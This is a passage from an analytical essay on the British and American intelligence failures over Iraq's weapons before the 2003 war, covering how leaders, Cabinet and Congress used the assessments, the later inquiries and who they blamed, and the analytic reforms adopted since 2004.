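Scarlett later recalled the reaction to searches that found nothing as "UNMOVIC aren't much use and we will find it". He thought officials would have changed their minds if the inspections had gone on longer. Julian Miller, who ran the Assessments Staff, said it was impossible to tell whether a failed lead meant the intelligence was bad or the inspectors had arrived too late. This was a real difficulty, and Blix himself still tended to think that Iraq was hiding something. Even without settling the question, a review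 could have shown Blair that very little evidence now supported the nuclear claims and that confidence in the rest should be lower than in September.

Manning asked Scarlett how strong the evidence was. On 17 March, the day the Cabinet decided to go to war, Scarlett replied that the JIC was clear that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and could produce more. He called the inspectors' failure to find them "disappointing" but "not wholly unexpected".

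When the Iraq Inquiry asked Blair whether he had challenged the intelligence, he said that a prime minister has "got to rely on the people doing it". That is a reasonable answer about an informant's reliability but a less persuasive one about the inspections, because Blair had heard Blix's doubts directly and needed no expertise to ask the JIC for a written response to them.

### What the Cabinet asked

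Iraq was on the Cabinet's agenda 24 times in the year before the war, so ministers had plenty of chances to ask questions. But they mostly heard spoken updates from Blair, Straw and Geoff Hoon. Officials had written papers that Butler's committee thought excellent, but the Cabinet never discussed them. A minister outside the inner circle therefore had nothing to show his advisers before a meeting. The Cabinet's committee on defence and overseas policy did not meet. Instead, a small group of ministers, officials and military officers shaped decisions in some 25 meetings.

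In February 2003 Blair asked Scarlett to brief Cabinet ministers in small groups. The script repeated the dossier's judgement that Iraq had a usable chemical and biological capability. It also contained useful warnings that very little significant new intelligence on Iraq's capabilities had arrived since September, and that Iraq might not be able to deliver chemical or biological agents efficiently with its shorter-range missiles. Lord Turnbull, then Cabinet Secretary, told the Iraq Inquiry that ministers were "all very conditioned by the intelligence presentation". Bruce George, who chaired the Commons Defence Committee, had a similar briefing and thought the evidence "sufficiently compelling" to justify military operations.

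Robin Cook, who was Foreign Secretary from 1997 to 2001 and was used to reading intelligence, came to a different view. At his briefing on 20 February he asked how the threat from battlefield weapons compared with that from missiles that could hit foreign cities. He asked whether Iraq could put its agents into weapons, whether containment had worked, and whether the programmes had developed since 1998.

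Scarlett answered that Iraq could deliver chemical and biological agents on the battlefield but might not have managed to make suitable warheads for its permitted missiles. The threat to cities came from up to 20 older, longer-range missiles that the JIC believed Iraq had kept. Scarlett said later that Cook had asked for more detail than other ministers and had not disputed what he heard, but had interpreted it differently. Cook found the briefing "impressive in its integrity" and concluded that Saddam probably had no weapons he could use against large civilian targets.

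Cook resigned on 17 March. In his speech to the Commons that evening, he said that Iraq "probably has no weapons of mass destruction in the commonly understood sense" (Cook, 2003). He asked why it was urgent to remove a capacity Iraq had had for twenty years, while inspectors were there to stop Saddam from adding to it. He also pointed out that the government could not both plan for a quick victory over a weak army and justify a pre-emptive war by the danger Saddam posed.

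Cook thought Iraq probably still had biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions, but searchers later found no stocks of either, only a few old shells. The main reason he gave for resigning was that the war lacked international agreement and domestic support, an objection that did not depend on the intelligence. But he accepted most of what Scarlett told him and still saw that it did not amount to an urgent threat. He had asked what the weapons could reach and what had changed, and any of his colleagues could have asked the same questions.

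### Strong factual grounds

Blair also had a legal reason to examine the evidence. In March 2002 officials had advised ministers that the Security Council would want proof of Iraqi violations that was "incontrovertible and of large-scale activity", and that the intelligence was not robust enough to provide it.

A year later the question was whether Britain could fight without a new Security Council resolution. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary*, until 27 February 2003 Downing Street could not have been sure that Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, would advise that it could. In his formal advice of 7 March, Goldsmith set out competing interpretations of resolution 1441. He advised that, without a new resolution, Blair himself had to be satisfied, on "strong factual grounds", that Iraq had wasted its final opportunity to disarm, and there had to be demonstrable "hard evidence"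 that Iraq was not complying and co-operating.

The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the legal basis for military action* records that Goldsmith pointed Blair to the inspectors and the atomic energy agency for that evidence, saying their views would be highly significant. Blix and ElBaradei gave those views to the Security Council the same day.

On 13 March Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that Britain could act lawfully without a further resolution. His office wrote to Downing Street the next day. *Advice on the legal basis for military action* quotes the letter, which called strong evidence of Iraq's failure to comply "an essential part of the legal basis". His office asked Downing Street to confirm that Blair believed Iraq had committed further breaches. Blair's private secretary replied on 15 March that this was "indeed the Prime Minister's unequivocal view". The reply cited Iraq's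 false statements or omissions and its failure to co-operate, in language taken almost word for word from the resolution. Neither letter mentioned the inspectors' views.

Butler's committee heard that Blair had taken account of the whole intelligence picture and information from UNMOVIC. The Iraq Inquiry could not establish which specific grounds he had relied on. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Chilcot report*, Sir John Chilcot called Downing Street's reply "perfunctory" and said there was no other formal record of the decision.

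Pullinger (2004), in *Lord Butler's Report on UK Intelligence*, doubts that Blair met Goldsmith's condition, and argues that hard evidence should have included some actual weapons or other proof that they existed. That is more than Goldsmith required, because his condition concerned Iraq's compliance, not its stocks. Someone could have written a respectable case that Iraq was in breach. Iraq had built missiles that exceeded the range limit, and Scarlett later argued that its December declaration would have fallen short even if Britain had known the truth, partly because Iraq had not explained the secret destruction of its chemical agents in 1991.

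Nobody required Blair to make a written case. He wanted to act on the evidence and was also the person who had to be satisfied by it, so he could meet that condition by saying that he was satisfied. A written case would have had to address Blix's report that he could inspect freely and ElBaradei's findings on the nuclear programme. Chilcot thought the government should have asked Goldsmith for written advice on how Blair could take the decision without a majority in the Security Council.

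The Cabinet had even less information. On 17 March Goldsmith took ministers through the nine-point answer he was giving to Parliament that day. It set out the argument that war was lawful but left out the competing interpretations from his earlier advice, and stated that it was "plain" that Iraq had failed to comply.

### Congress and the October estimate

Senators, not the White House, had asked for the October estimate. The first requests came from Richard Durbin, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, and Bob Graham, its Democratic chairman. The agencies approved the estimate on 1 October. The House of Representatives voted to authorise force on 10 October and the Senate did so early on 11 October, so members had about ten days to read some ninety pages under secure conditions.

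Few members of Congress seem to have read the full estimate. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. That figure depends on the account of congressional aides who looked after the secret copies. Some members who did not read the estimate had briefings on it.

Members who read the full estimate could have noticed, without knowing anything about centrifuges, that the agencies disagreed and that the summary was firmer than the pages behind it. Members who relied on the public White Paper could not make that comparison. Graham read the estimate and voted against the war. He later wrote that he had been troubled by the dissents and by the lack of sources whom American officers had verified. But other members of his committee had the same access and voted in favour, so reading the whole document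 did not guarantee scepticism.

The timing of the vote mattered at least as much. Congress authorised force more than six weeks before the inspections began, leaving the decision to Bush, and did not vote again when the results came in. The House of Commons voted on 18 March, after Blix's and ElBaradei's reports, so MPs could have taken them into account.

### What other governments concluded

The apparent agreement of their allies reassured British officials. In early March Scarlett and Manning flew to Mexico and Chile, which had seats on the Security Council, to win support for a new resolution. Scarlett told President Vicente Fox of Mexico that Britain's allies, including the Europeans, had "no serious differences of substance" with its assessment. He told President Ricardo Lagos of Chile that the French view was similar, apart from details such as how far Saddam could turn his chemical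 and biological agents into weapons.

That detail was close to the question that had led Cook to doubt the threat. Blix had also told Blair on 20 February that the French and Germans were "unsure" about the mobile laboratories. Germany's doubts deserved particular attention because its intelligence service was handling Curveball, the main source for the laboratories. Fox and Lagos, much like ordinary MPs, had to judge the evidence from an official's description of it. Britain never won enough votes on the council to pass the resolution.

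Canada offers a closer comparison, because it shared intelligence with the United States and Britain. Alan Barnes, a former Canadian intelligence analyst, argued in the journal Intelligence and National Security in 2020 that Canada's assessments of Iraqi weapons had been more cautious than those of its allies and generally more accurate. Barnes had worked in the office that produced them, so he may not be impartial about the reasons for its success. Canadian analysts also had less at stake than British analysts did. Even so, the comparison suggests that analysts could read the shared reports without reaching the firm conclusions that London and Washington reached. Canada stayed out of the invasion, though its prime minister, Jean Chrétien, gave the lack of a new UN resolution as the reason.

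### Did the intelligence drive the decision?

All this assumes better questions could have changed something. Tam Dalyell, a veteran Labour MP, thought the policy had driven the intelligence when it should have been the other way round. If he was right, a more sceptical JIC might simply have made the government look for other arguments.

Good evidence supports this view. Butler's committee found that no new intelligence lay behind Britain's tougher policy in early 2002. Blair agreed with an official paper that said what had changed was "not the pace of Saddam Hussein's WMD programmes but our tolerance of them". A meeting he chaired on 23 July 2002 noted that Iraq's capabilities were smaller than those of other states of concern. The committee's list of what the government had used the intelligence for included planning a possible campaign, persuading the public and other countries, and helping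 the inspectors, but not deciding whether Iraq was the most urgent threat.

The American decision depended on it even less. Pullinger argues that Bush was set on invading whatever Saddam did. He thinks Blair mainly wanted to enforce the UN's demands and would have left Saddam in power if he had fully complied. On this account, Britain could only choose whether to join a war that the United States would have won without it, and British ministers could not have prevented the American invasion by questioning the case for war.

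But a leader who has made up his mind still needs other people's consent. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist whose 2011 book Mauroni summarises, argues that leaders in both countries used intelligence to overcome opposition at home by playing down doubts and exaggerating the future threat. They would not have needed to do that if intelligence had no effect on their opponents. Blair had to win over his party, Parliament and the Attorney General, and his case to all of them rested on Iraq's weapons. Closer scrutiny was therefore more likely to keep Britain out of the war than to prevent it.

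Timing was the weakest part of the case. When Butler's report came out, Cook told Blair that the war might still have been justified but that there had been "no urgent necessity" for it. Blair replied that he had never called the threat imminent, but that after September 11 "we could not wait around for it to materialise". This argument about future dangers would have been just as strong a few months later, when the inspectors would have known more. Pullinger reports that the Conservative MP John Baron thought Britain would have lost nothing by giving the inspectors a little longer and had instead rushed to meet an American timetable.

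Blair answered that Saddam would never have co-operated without an ultimatum. He said he had told the Americans that Blix needed more time, but that France would not accept any resolution with an ultimatum. Clare Short, who left the Cabinet over Iraq soon after the invasion, disputed this. Citing Blix's memoir, she said that most of the council, including France, would have accepted tests and a deadline, but would not let Britain and the United States decide on their own whether Iraq had passed. Blair may have been right that Saddam responded only to pressure, but the troops in the Gulf were already providing it, and Iraq had been destroying its missiles since the beginning of March.

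## How the inquiries divided responsibility

British and American investigators largely agreed about what had gone wrong but disagreed more about who was to blame, partly because governments and committees had set them different questions. O'Halpin (2005), in *British Intelligence and the Case for Confronting Iraq*, argues that the government limited the damage from the British inquiries when it wrote their terms of reference, but does not dismiss the inquiries as cover-ups.

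### What each inquiry could judge

On 29 May 2003 the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan said that the government had probably known the 45-minute claim was wrong before publishing it, and that Downing Street had ordered officials to "sex up" the dossier. His source was David Kelly, who killed himself on 17 July, after the Ministry of Defence confirmed his name to journalists. The next day a Cabinet minister asked Lord Hutton to investigate the circumstances of Kelly's death.

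Hutton (2004), in *Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Death of Dr David Kelly*, ruled that his terms of reference did not cover whether the intelligence had been strong enough to justify a war, although several public figures wanted him to consider this. He also declined to consider whether intelligence was unreliable even though the JIC had approved it and ministers had believed it.

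Hutton could still decide whether the government had been honest, and he found that it had. If "sexed up" meant making the case against Saddam as strong as the intelligence allowed, he accepted that the term could apply. But he thought listeners would have understood Gilligan to mean that officials had added intelligence they knew or believed to be false, and he found that they had not. He mainly criticised the BBC, whose editors had not seen Gilligan's script and whose managers had not properly investigated the government's complaints. He also criticised the Ministry of Defence for not telling Kelly that its press office would confirm his name.

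Hutton's remit also affected how he handled the objections that Brian Jones, a defence intelligence analyst, had made to the dossier's wording. He recorded that senior officials had considered the objections and not acted on them, but he took the matter no further. Butler's committee, whose job was to examine the intelligence, later found that Jones had been right.

The Commons Foreign Affairs Committee was free to ask whether ministers had given Parliament accurate and complete information, but it could not get the evidence. Its chairman wrote to the heads of the intelligence bodies, and none replied. Jack Straw told the committee that the heads would not appear, and read it extracts from one JIC assessment in private. The committee admitted that without access it could not know whether the intelligence was faulty, yet it concluded that ministers "did not mislead Parliament". It could fairly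 have said only that it had found no evidence that they misled Parliament.

It had more success with a second dossier, which a team under Alastair Campbell had issued in February 2003. The team had copied much of it from published articles without acknowledgement. Blair did not know this when he described the dossier to MPs as "further intelligence".

The Intelligence and Security Committee saw far more secret material, but Blair appointed its members and received its reports. According to Hennessy's *The Lightning Flash on the Road to Baghdad* (2004), the committee later complained that it had not received eight relevant JIC papers.

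In February 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed unanimously to examine whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence, but left this for a second phase. That order made some sense, because the committee had to establish what the intelligence said before comparing speeches with it, but it does not explain a delay of four years. The committee published its criticism of the agencies four months before the 2004 presidential election and its findings on the politicians seven months before Bush left office. Crail reports that the later findings still left out lower-level officials and statements made before the summer of 2002.

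Bush let his own WMD Commission read daily briefs that he had refused to show the senators, but he did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

The British government gave Lord Butler less than six months to examine how intelligence was gathered, evaluated and used, and did not ask him to examine the decision to go to war. The leaders of the two main opposition parties thought this remit too narrow and refused to nominate members. *Whitehall and the Iraq War* (Aldrich, 2005) argues that none of the four British inquiries of 2003 and 2004 dealt with how intelligence fits into modern policy-making.

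Sir John Chilcot's inquiry had the widest remit. Gordon Brown, Blair's successor, set it up in 2009 to examine British policy on Iraq over the previous eight years. In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, Chilcot (2016) said its questions included whether invading had been "right and necessary", which the earlier British inquiries had not been free to decide. He concluded that the invasion had not been a last resort.

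Chilcot also criticised more people. An analysis in The Conversation picks out Blair, the JIC and Sir Richard Dearlove, who had personally promoted intelligence on chemical weapons that nobody had properly evaluated. It also mentions the Foreign Office, whose advice to ministers in December 2001 was firmer than the JIC's assessments and left out their caveats. But Prendergast notes that Chilcot gave no view on whether the war was lawful, which Chilcot thought only a proper court could decide. He reported thirteen years after the invasion and nine years after Blair left office.

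| Inquiry | Who set it up | What it could judge | What it lacked | Whom it faulted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs Committee, 2003 | The committee itself | What the government told Parliament | Intelligence chiefs as witnesses; JIC papers, apart from extracts | Campbell, for chairing a meeting on intelligence; the team behind the February dossier | It complained again in 2004 that the government had not co-operated |
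| Intelligence and Security Committee, 2003 | The committee, whose members Blair appointed | Whether the assessments and dossier reflected the intelligence | Eight JIC papers | The dossier's drafters, for leaving out context; nobody for political pressure | It discovered the missing papers and complained in 2004 |
| Hutton, 2004 | A minister in Blair's Cabinet | The circumstances of Kelly's death | Knowledge that SIS had withdrawn two reports | The BBC; the Ministry of Defence, over its treatment of Kelly | Resignations at the BBC |
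| Senate committee, first phase, 2004 | The committee itself | The agencies' collection and analysis | The president's daily briefs | Analysts and their managers | More support for reforming the agencies |
| Butler, 2004 | The British government | The gathering, evaluation and use of intelligence | A remit to judge the decision for war | SIS's checks and the JIC collectively; no individual official | A government paper in 2005 on carrying out its conclusions |
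| WMD Commission, 2005 | Bush | The agencies' performance | Authority to examine policymakers' use of intelligence | The agencies | Bush accepted most of its recommendations |
| Senate committee, second phase, 2006 to 2008 | The committee itself | Post-war findings and officials' public statements | Replies from the officials it criticised | Bush, Cheney, Powell and Rumsfeld, for particular statements | No penalties |
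| Iraq Inquiry, 2016 | Brown | British policy from 2001 to 2009 | Power to compel witnesses | Blair, the JIC, SIS and the Foreign Office, among others | Blair accepted responsibility; no penalties |

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they contributed, whether they knew or should have known that something was wrong, and whether they were free to act differently. Two common alternatives are to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, which ignores what the subordinates did, and to blame the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual in it off.

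For example, most of the fault for the 45-minute claim lies with the JIC, which left out its own staff's view that the report concerned battlefield munitions. Blair is less to blame because he did not know of that view when he repeated the claim in his foreword, but he could have asked before he signed it.

Butler's committee saw the decision to publish the dossier in the JIC's name as more of a collective responsibility. In a press statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute, Butler called it a mistaken judgement, but "a collective one for which Mr Scarlett should not bear personal responsibility". This is partly fair, because Downing Street had wanted the JIC's name on the dossier and the JIC had agreed, so punishing only Scarlett, its chairman, would have made him a scapegoat. But Hutton had found that Scarlett had overall responsibility for drafting the dossier, and a chairman is better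 placed to object than an ordinary member, so he and the other members need not share responsibility equally.

Poor records made it harder to divide responsibility. Blair's chief of staff told the Hutton inquiry that officials took minutes at only three of the roughly 17 meetings held in Downing Street each day.

The word "responsibility" adds to the confusion because it can mean answering for a decision, being at fault for it or suffering consequences for it. Leaders answer for a decision when they explain it to people entitled to judge it. They are at fault if they did something a careful person in their position would not have done, and they suffer consequences if they lose something because of the decision, such as their job or reputation. A minister may have to answer for a subordinate's mistake without being at fault, and someone at fault may lose nothing.

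### What happened to the people

Blair answered for the war at length in Parliament and before several inquiries. On the day of Butler's report, Blair (2004) told MPs that he accepted "full personal responsibility for the way in which the issue was presented", and for any errors that resulted. But he also said that nobody had lied, that the argument about good faith should end, and that he could not honestly call removing Saddam a mistake. Michael Howard, the Conservative leader, replied that the agencies' "qualified judgments became his unqualified certainties" and asked whether the country would believe Blair if he ever made such a case again. Blair pointed out that Howard had supported the war and still did.

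In 2016 Blair accepted responsibility for the decision itself, promising to do so "without exception or excuse" (Tony Blair Institute, *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry*, 2016). BBC News reported that he still maintained he had acted in good faith.

Thompson had warned that accepting full responsibility can become a ritual that does a leader no harm and discourages further questions. President Kennedy accepted it after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and became more popular. Blair did not benefit in that way, but his words did not commit him to anything specific. In 2004 he also said that nobody should blame the intelligence agencies for any mistakes. This was generous, but hard to reconcile with Butler's criticisms of SIS, which Blair accepted in the same speech.

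No institution penalised Blair over the war, though his reputation suffered badly. Voters re-elected him in May 2005 with a much smaller majority, and he resigned in 2007. JURIST's *UK entry into Iraq War not justified* (2016) mentions a newspaper report that the International Criminal Court would not prosecute him. At the time, that court could not try anyone for starting a war of aggression. In November 2016 the Commons voted by 439 to 70 against a further investigation into whether he had misled MPs. The following year the High Court blocked a private prosecution because English law has no crime of aggression.

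Bush won re-election in November 2004, nearly four years before the Senate committee reported on his public statements. He said in December 2005 that much of the intelligence had been wrong and that he was responsible for the decision to invade.

George Tenet announced in June 2004 that he was leaving the CIA for personal reasons, and left in July, just after the Senate committee's first report. In December Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Five Republican senators led by Saxby Chambliss had written in comments attached to the report that Tenet, as the president's main intelligence briefer, had a duty to know that other agencies disagreed about the aluminium tubes. Three Democrats, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, raised a more serious matter, Tenet's testimony in February 2003 that the inspectors had all the agencies' information on the 105 most suspicious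 sites. The CIA's own records showed that it had passed on nothing about 29 of them, and Tenet did not correct his testimony when a senator repeatedly asked him to.

Scarlett became Chief of SIS in the summer of 2004 and held the post until 2009. Butler had publicly said he hoped Scarlett would not withdraw, but his report also recommended that future JIC chairmen be "demonstrably beyond influence" and probably in their last post. The Independent took this as a comment on Scarlett, who had met neither condition. More junior officials also faced few consequences. The Washington Post reported in 2005 that two of the Army analysts who had misjudged the tubes had received performance awards three years running.

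The people who most clearly lost their jobs because of an inquiry worked for the BBC. Chairman Gavyn Davies, director-general Greg Dyke and Gilligan all resigned within days of Hutton's report. Gilligan's most serious allegation was unfounded, but none of the three had any part in the decision to go to war.

### Did leaders bend the analysis?

The Senate committee approved its 2004 conclusions unanimously, but the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that its members divided by party over whether the Bush administration had pressured analysts. The answer affects how much blame belongs to the agencies, because if officials distorted the analysis, they cannot also claim that it misled them.

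Committee staff asked analysts across the agencies whether anyone had pressed them to change a judgement on Iraq's weapons, and they said no. The staff also interviewed five people who might have known of such pressure. An under secretary had berated one of them, a State Department analyst, and later tried to have him moved to other work. But their dispute was about Cuba, and the analyst kept his job and did not change his opinion. A DIA analyst said that people generally understood which assessments civilian officials at the Pentagon would welcome, but he could not give an example involving Iraq.

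Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times from September 2001 to February 2003. Analysts who briefed him remembered he listened and then asked questions. The committee found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce, influence or pressure analysts to change their weapons judgements.

Rockefeller thought this definition of pressure was too narrow, according to PBS (2004). With Levin and Durbin, he argued that senior officials had created pressure simply by announcing their conclusions publicly before the agencies wrote the October estimate. The three noted that the estimate's errors "all broke in one direction". They also quoted Richard Kerr, a former deputy head of the CIA who had reviewed its work on Iraq, as saying that officials kept asking analysts to write the same paper again. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation told the committee that the "hammering" was harder than any he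 had seen in 32 years at the agency.

Chambliss and his colleagues replied that answering hard questions is part of an analyst's job. Some of the analysts who had spoken to the ombudsman found the questioning unreasonable, but others did not, and CIA support staff told him that the agency's first answers had been unsatisfactory. The Republicans also warned that if repeated questions counted as improper, senators could not question intelligence rigorously either. They were right about that, and the weapons judgements would have benefited from harder questions. But if officials question only the papers that disappoint them, even polite questions will push the analysis towards what they want.

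Robert Jervis doubted that pressure explained the errors on weapons. Officials pushed the CIA hardest on Iraq's links with al-Qaeda, yet it mostly kept its sceptical view of them. The CIA's head of analysis told the Senate committee that the repeated questions she knew of had been about terrorism. The dates also support Jervis, because Curveball's reports began in 2000 and the CIA first linked the tubes to centrifuges in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks. Aldrich adds that Germany's intelligence service also believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, although its government opposed the war. Jervis did accept that the political atmosphere had encouraged too much certainty.

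Paul Pillar worked in that atmosphere as the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia. He oversaw the White Paper, a role he later said he regretted. In a 2006 article in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He compared the effect on analysts to a strong wind that always blows the same way, so that people lean with it without noticing. He did not claim that officials had ordered analysts to change their conclusions. Analysts influenced in this way could have honestly told the Senate committee that nobody had pressured them, so interviews cannot easily confirm or refute his account. The WMD Commission reached a fairly similar view. It found no political pressure to change judgements, but thought that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism.

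In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner examined several historical cases and concluded that leaders are most likely to politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and face strong opposition at home, because they then need the agencies' authority to win people over. He thought Iraq fitted this pattern, since British and American assessments became firmer in 2002 as both governments began to argue their case in public. But new reports also arrived in those months, so the timing alone does not show whether the governments' public arguments or the new reports made analysts more confident.

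In Britain the concern was how close the intelligence chiefs had come to Blair. Hennessy writes that Scarlett and Dearlove had studied the Suez crisis of 1956, when the prime minister ignored good advice from the JIC, and were determined to be heard. During the war they saw Blair for half an hour before each meeting of his inner group of ministers and officials. One experienced Cabinet Office official called this the "moth-and-the-flame" syndrome. Hutton could not completely rule out that Blair's desire for a strong dossier had "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and the other JIC members. Without that closeness, though, Blair might have paid less attention to them.

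The argument that intelligence was politicised is strongest for the documents analysts wrote for the public. Officials wanted the dossier and the White Paper for a political purpose, and important caveats disappeared from both. The argument is less convincing as an explanation of why analysts believed Iraq had weapons, because they had believed it for years and their counterparts in some sceptical countries believed it too.

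### "We relied on the experts"

Blair's defence was that he had believed what his intelligence agencies told him. He asked MPs in 2004 how people would have judged him if he had ignored a specific warning and the threat had later proved real. This is a strong answer to the charge of lying. Four British inquiries had by then accepted the government's good faith, and Chilcot later did not question the sincerity of Blair's beliefs. It is also a good answer to criticism that the sources were unreliable, because Blair could not have checked them himself.

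But relying on experts excuses a leader only for what the experts said. The JIC had told Blair that its intelligence was limited, but he told the public that the matter was "beyond doubt". He added that certainty himself, so he cannot blame the agencies for it. Bush and Cheney did much the same when they linked Iraq with al-Qaeda more closely than the CIA did.

Leaders who defend themselves by saying they relied on advice should also have taken in that advice, including its doubts. In July 2003 a White House official told reporters that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole October estimate. Bush seems to have challenged the evidence at least once. According to the reporter Bob Woodward, he was unimpressed by a CIA presentation on Iraq's weapons in December 2002 and asked whether this was the best the agency had. Tenet told him it was a "slam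 dunk". Tenet later said he meant that the agencies could easily improve the public case, not that the weapons certainly existed. In either version, Bush noticed that the evidence was thin but accepted a general assurance. He could have asked for the strongest dissent and the reasons for it. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, had already written a dissent on the nuclear programme.

The former head of INR told the Senate committee that if Powell had believed everything the agencies told him, "he'd be a fool". A leader who acted in good faith believed what he said, but he may still have been careless in checking it.

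### "The decision was not ours"

Intelligence officers can answer that they only give advice, while elected leaders decide. No analyst chose to invade Iraq, and the leaders who did had reasons that did not come from the agencies. If governments punished analysts whenever a policy based on their work went wrong, analysts would learn to avoid definite judgments.

This clears them of responsibility for the war but not for the quality of their advice, which they knew Congress wanted for its debate on the use of force. Under Thompson's approach, advisers are not excused just because someone else makes the final decision. Several analysts signed judgements in October 2002 that were firmer than the evidence, and they were at fault for that even if Congress would have voted for war anyway.

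The defence is weaker still for officials who helped publish the case. The JIC's members could have pointed out, without opposing the war or resigning, that Blair's foreword went further than their own judgements.

The former head of INR went further, saying that if Powell did not accept his analysts' view, it was "our fault, not his", because they had not been persuasive enough. That asks too much of the analysts, who had set out their dissent on the nuclear programme clearly and in writing. If they also had to win every argument, they would become advocates themselves. Once they had given Powell their reasons, it was up to him to weigh them.

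Leaders say they trusted the agencies' judgement, and the agencies say leaders decided what to do with it. As a result, nobody answers for the certainty added along the way, even though the drafts and speeches often show who added it.

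## Reforms since 2004 and their test over Iran

Few officials lost their jobs as a result of the inquiries, but both governments changed how their agencies check sources, express doubt and handle disagreement. They did much less to change how leaders use the intelligence. The new rules were tested in 2025 and 2026, when President Donald Trump publicly rejected his agencies' view of Iran's nuclear programme and later went to war with the country.

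### What Britain changed

In March 2005 the British government published a paper on how it was carrying out the Butler Review's conclusions. SIS now had a senior officer working full-time on source evaluation and report quality, with more resources and new lines of management. These changes answered Butler's criticism of how SIS had checked its sources on Iraq.

Davies traces the weakness back further than Butler did. Until 1979 the officers who checked reports had their own director, who sat on SIS's board alongside the head of operations. SIS then merged checking with operations. This made the checkers more alert to fabrication, because they knew the agents better. But case officers grow loyal to their agents, and a former officer told Davies that this tends to "make sheep out of goats", while the checkers are there to ensure that "goats remain goats". After the Cold War SIS cut its senior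 staff by 40% and put the checkers under the regional heads of operations. One senior officer is a useful safeguard, but a weaker one than a director with a seat on the board.

Other changes matched particular mistakes over Iraq:

- Brian Jones's branch had not seen the report that his managers used to overrule him. SIS and the Defence Intelligence Staff agreed a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people when necessary. Defence analysts also got a nominated officer to whom they could take a professional objection.
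- Nobody had examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons. The Assessments Staff grew by about a third and gained a permanent team to challenge the JIC's drafts.
- The JIC had put its warning about limited intelligence deep in the text. Its assessments now carry a box describing how much evidence lies behind them.
- Worst-case judgements for military planners had become the general view. The JIC now normally gives the most likely case and labels any worst case clearly.
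- If JIC members cannot agree, the chairman now records the dissent on the face of the assessment.

The government was less firm about who should lead defence intelligence. Butler wanted the deputy head to be an intelligence specialist unless there was a good reason otherwise. The Ministry of Defence saw the advantages but said the job needed wider skills, and offered more training for its intelligence staff.

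The government also created a professional head of intelligence analysis to improve training and methods. According to the UK Government's *Joint Intelligence Organisation*, the post-holder now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require analysts to keep a fully referenced copy of each paper so an auditor can trace a judgement to its evidence. Analysts should also be able to imagine evidence that would contradict their hypothesis, a rule that would have made it harder to treat Iraq's denials as signs of guilt.

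Ministers accepted only a few obligations themselves. They promised to keep the government's case separate from the JIC's assessment whenever they published intelligence, and to run any small group planning a war as a formal Cabinet committee. Officials also circulated a confidential guide to the limits of intelligence, which ministers were free to ignore. None of these measures would have required Blair to explain in March 2003 why he was satisfied that Iraq was in breach of its obligations.

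### What the United States changed

The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the U.S. intelligence agencies, which the head of the CIA had previously done while also running the CIA. The director must assign someone to ensure that agencies do "red-team" analysis where appropriate. Someone who takes no part in writing assessments must regularly check whether finished ones describe their sources properly and separate evidence from assumption. Analysts can report political pressure or poor methods to a designated official, and the law now also requires an annual survey of analysts about objectivity.

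The detailed rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, which replaced a first version from 2007. Several of its nine standards on method seem written in response to the October 2002 estimate. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain how the judgement would change if it were wrong. That would have exposed the chain of reasoning that began with the tanker truck. They should also explain changes from earlier assessments, so the analysts in 2002 would have had to justify their much higher figure for Iraq's chemical stockpile.

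A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), deals with the problem of Curveball. Analysts must cite the most original source they can and describe anything that affects its credibility, such as an informant's access and motives and whether anyone has validated him. The directive also encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which ones actually corroborate each other. A reader of such a summary in 2002 could have seen how heavily the case for mobile laboratories rested on Curveball.

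The directive has two gaps that would have mattered before the Iraq war. In an urgent crisis, an agency can send out a paper and add the sourcing up to 30 days later. On that timetable, Congress could have voted on Iraq in 2002 before seeing any of the sourcing. Agencies also have to remove the sourcing from anything they publish, so readers of a new White Paper would know no more about its informants than readers of the 2002 one did.

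It is also hard to tell whether an analyst has met the standards. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises a study in which Marcoci and colleagues asked people to rate intelligence papers against the standards. Individual raters were unreliable, and only groups of at least three produced dependable scores.

### What "likely" means

Readers of the October estimate could take "probably" to mean anything from slightly more likely than not to almost certain. The United States and the United Kingdom now define such words as ranges of probability. The table compares the ranges in ICD 203 with those in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

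| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

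The American and British scales differ enough to cause misunderstandings between the allies. American analysts would call an event with a 42% chance "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying.

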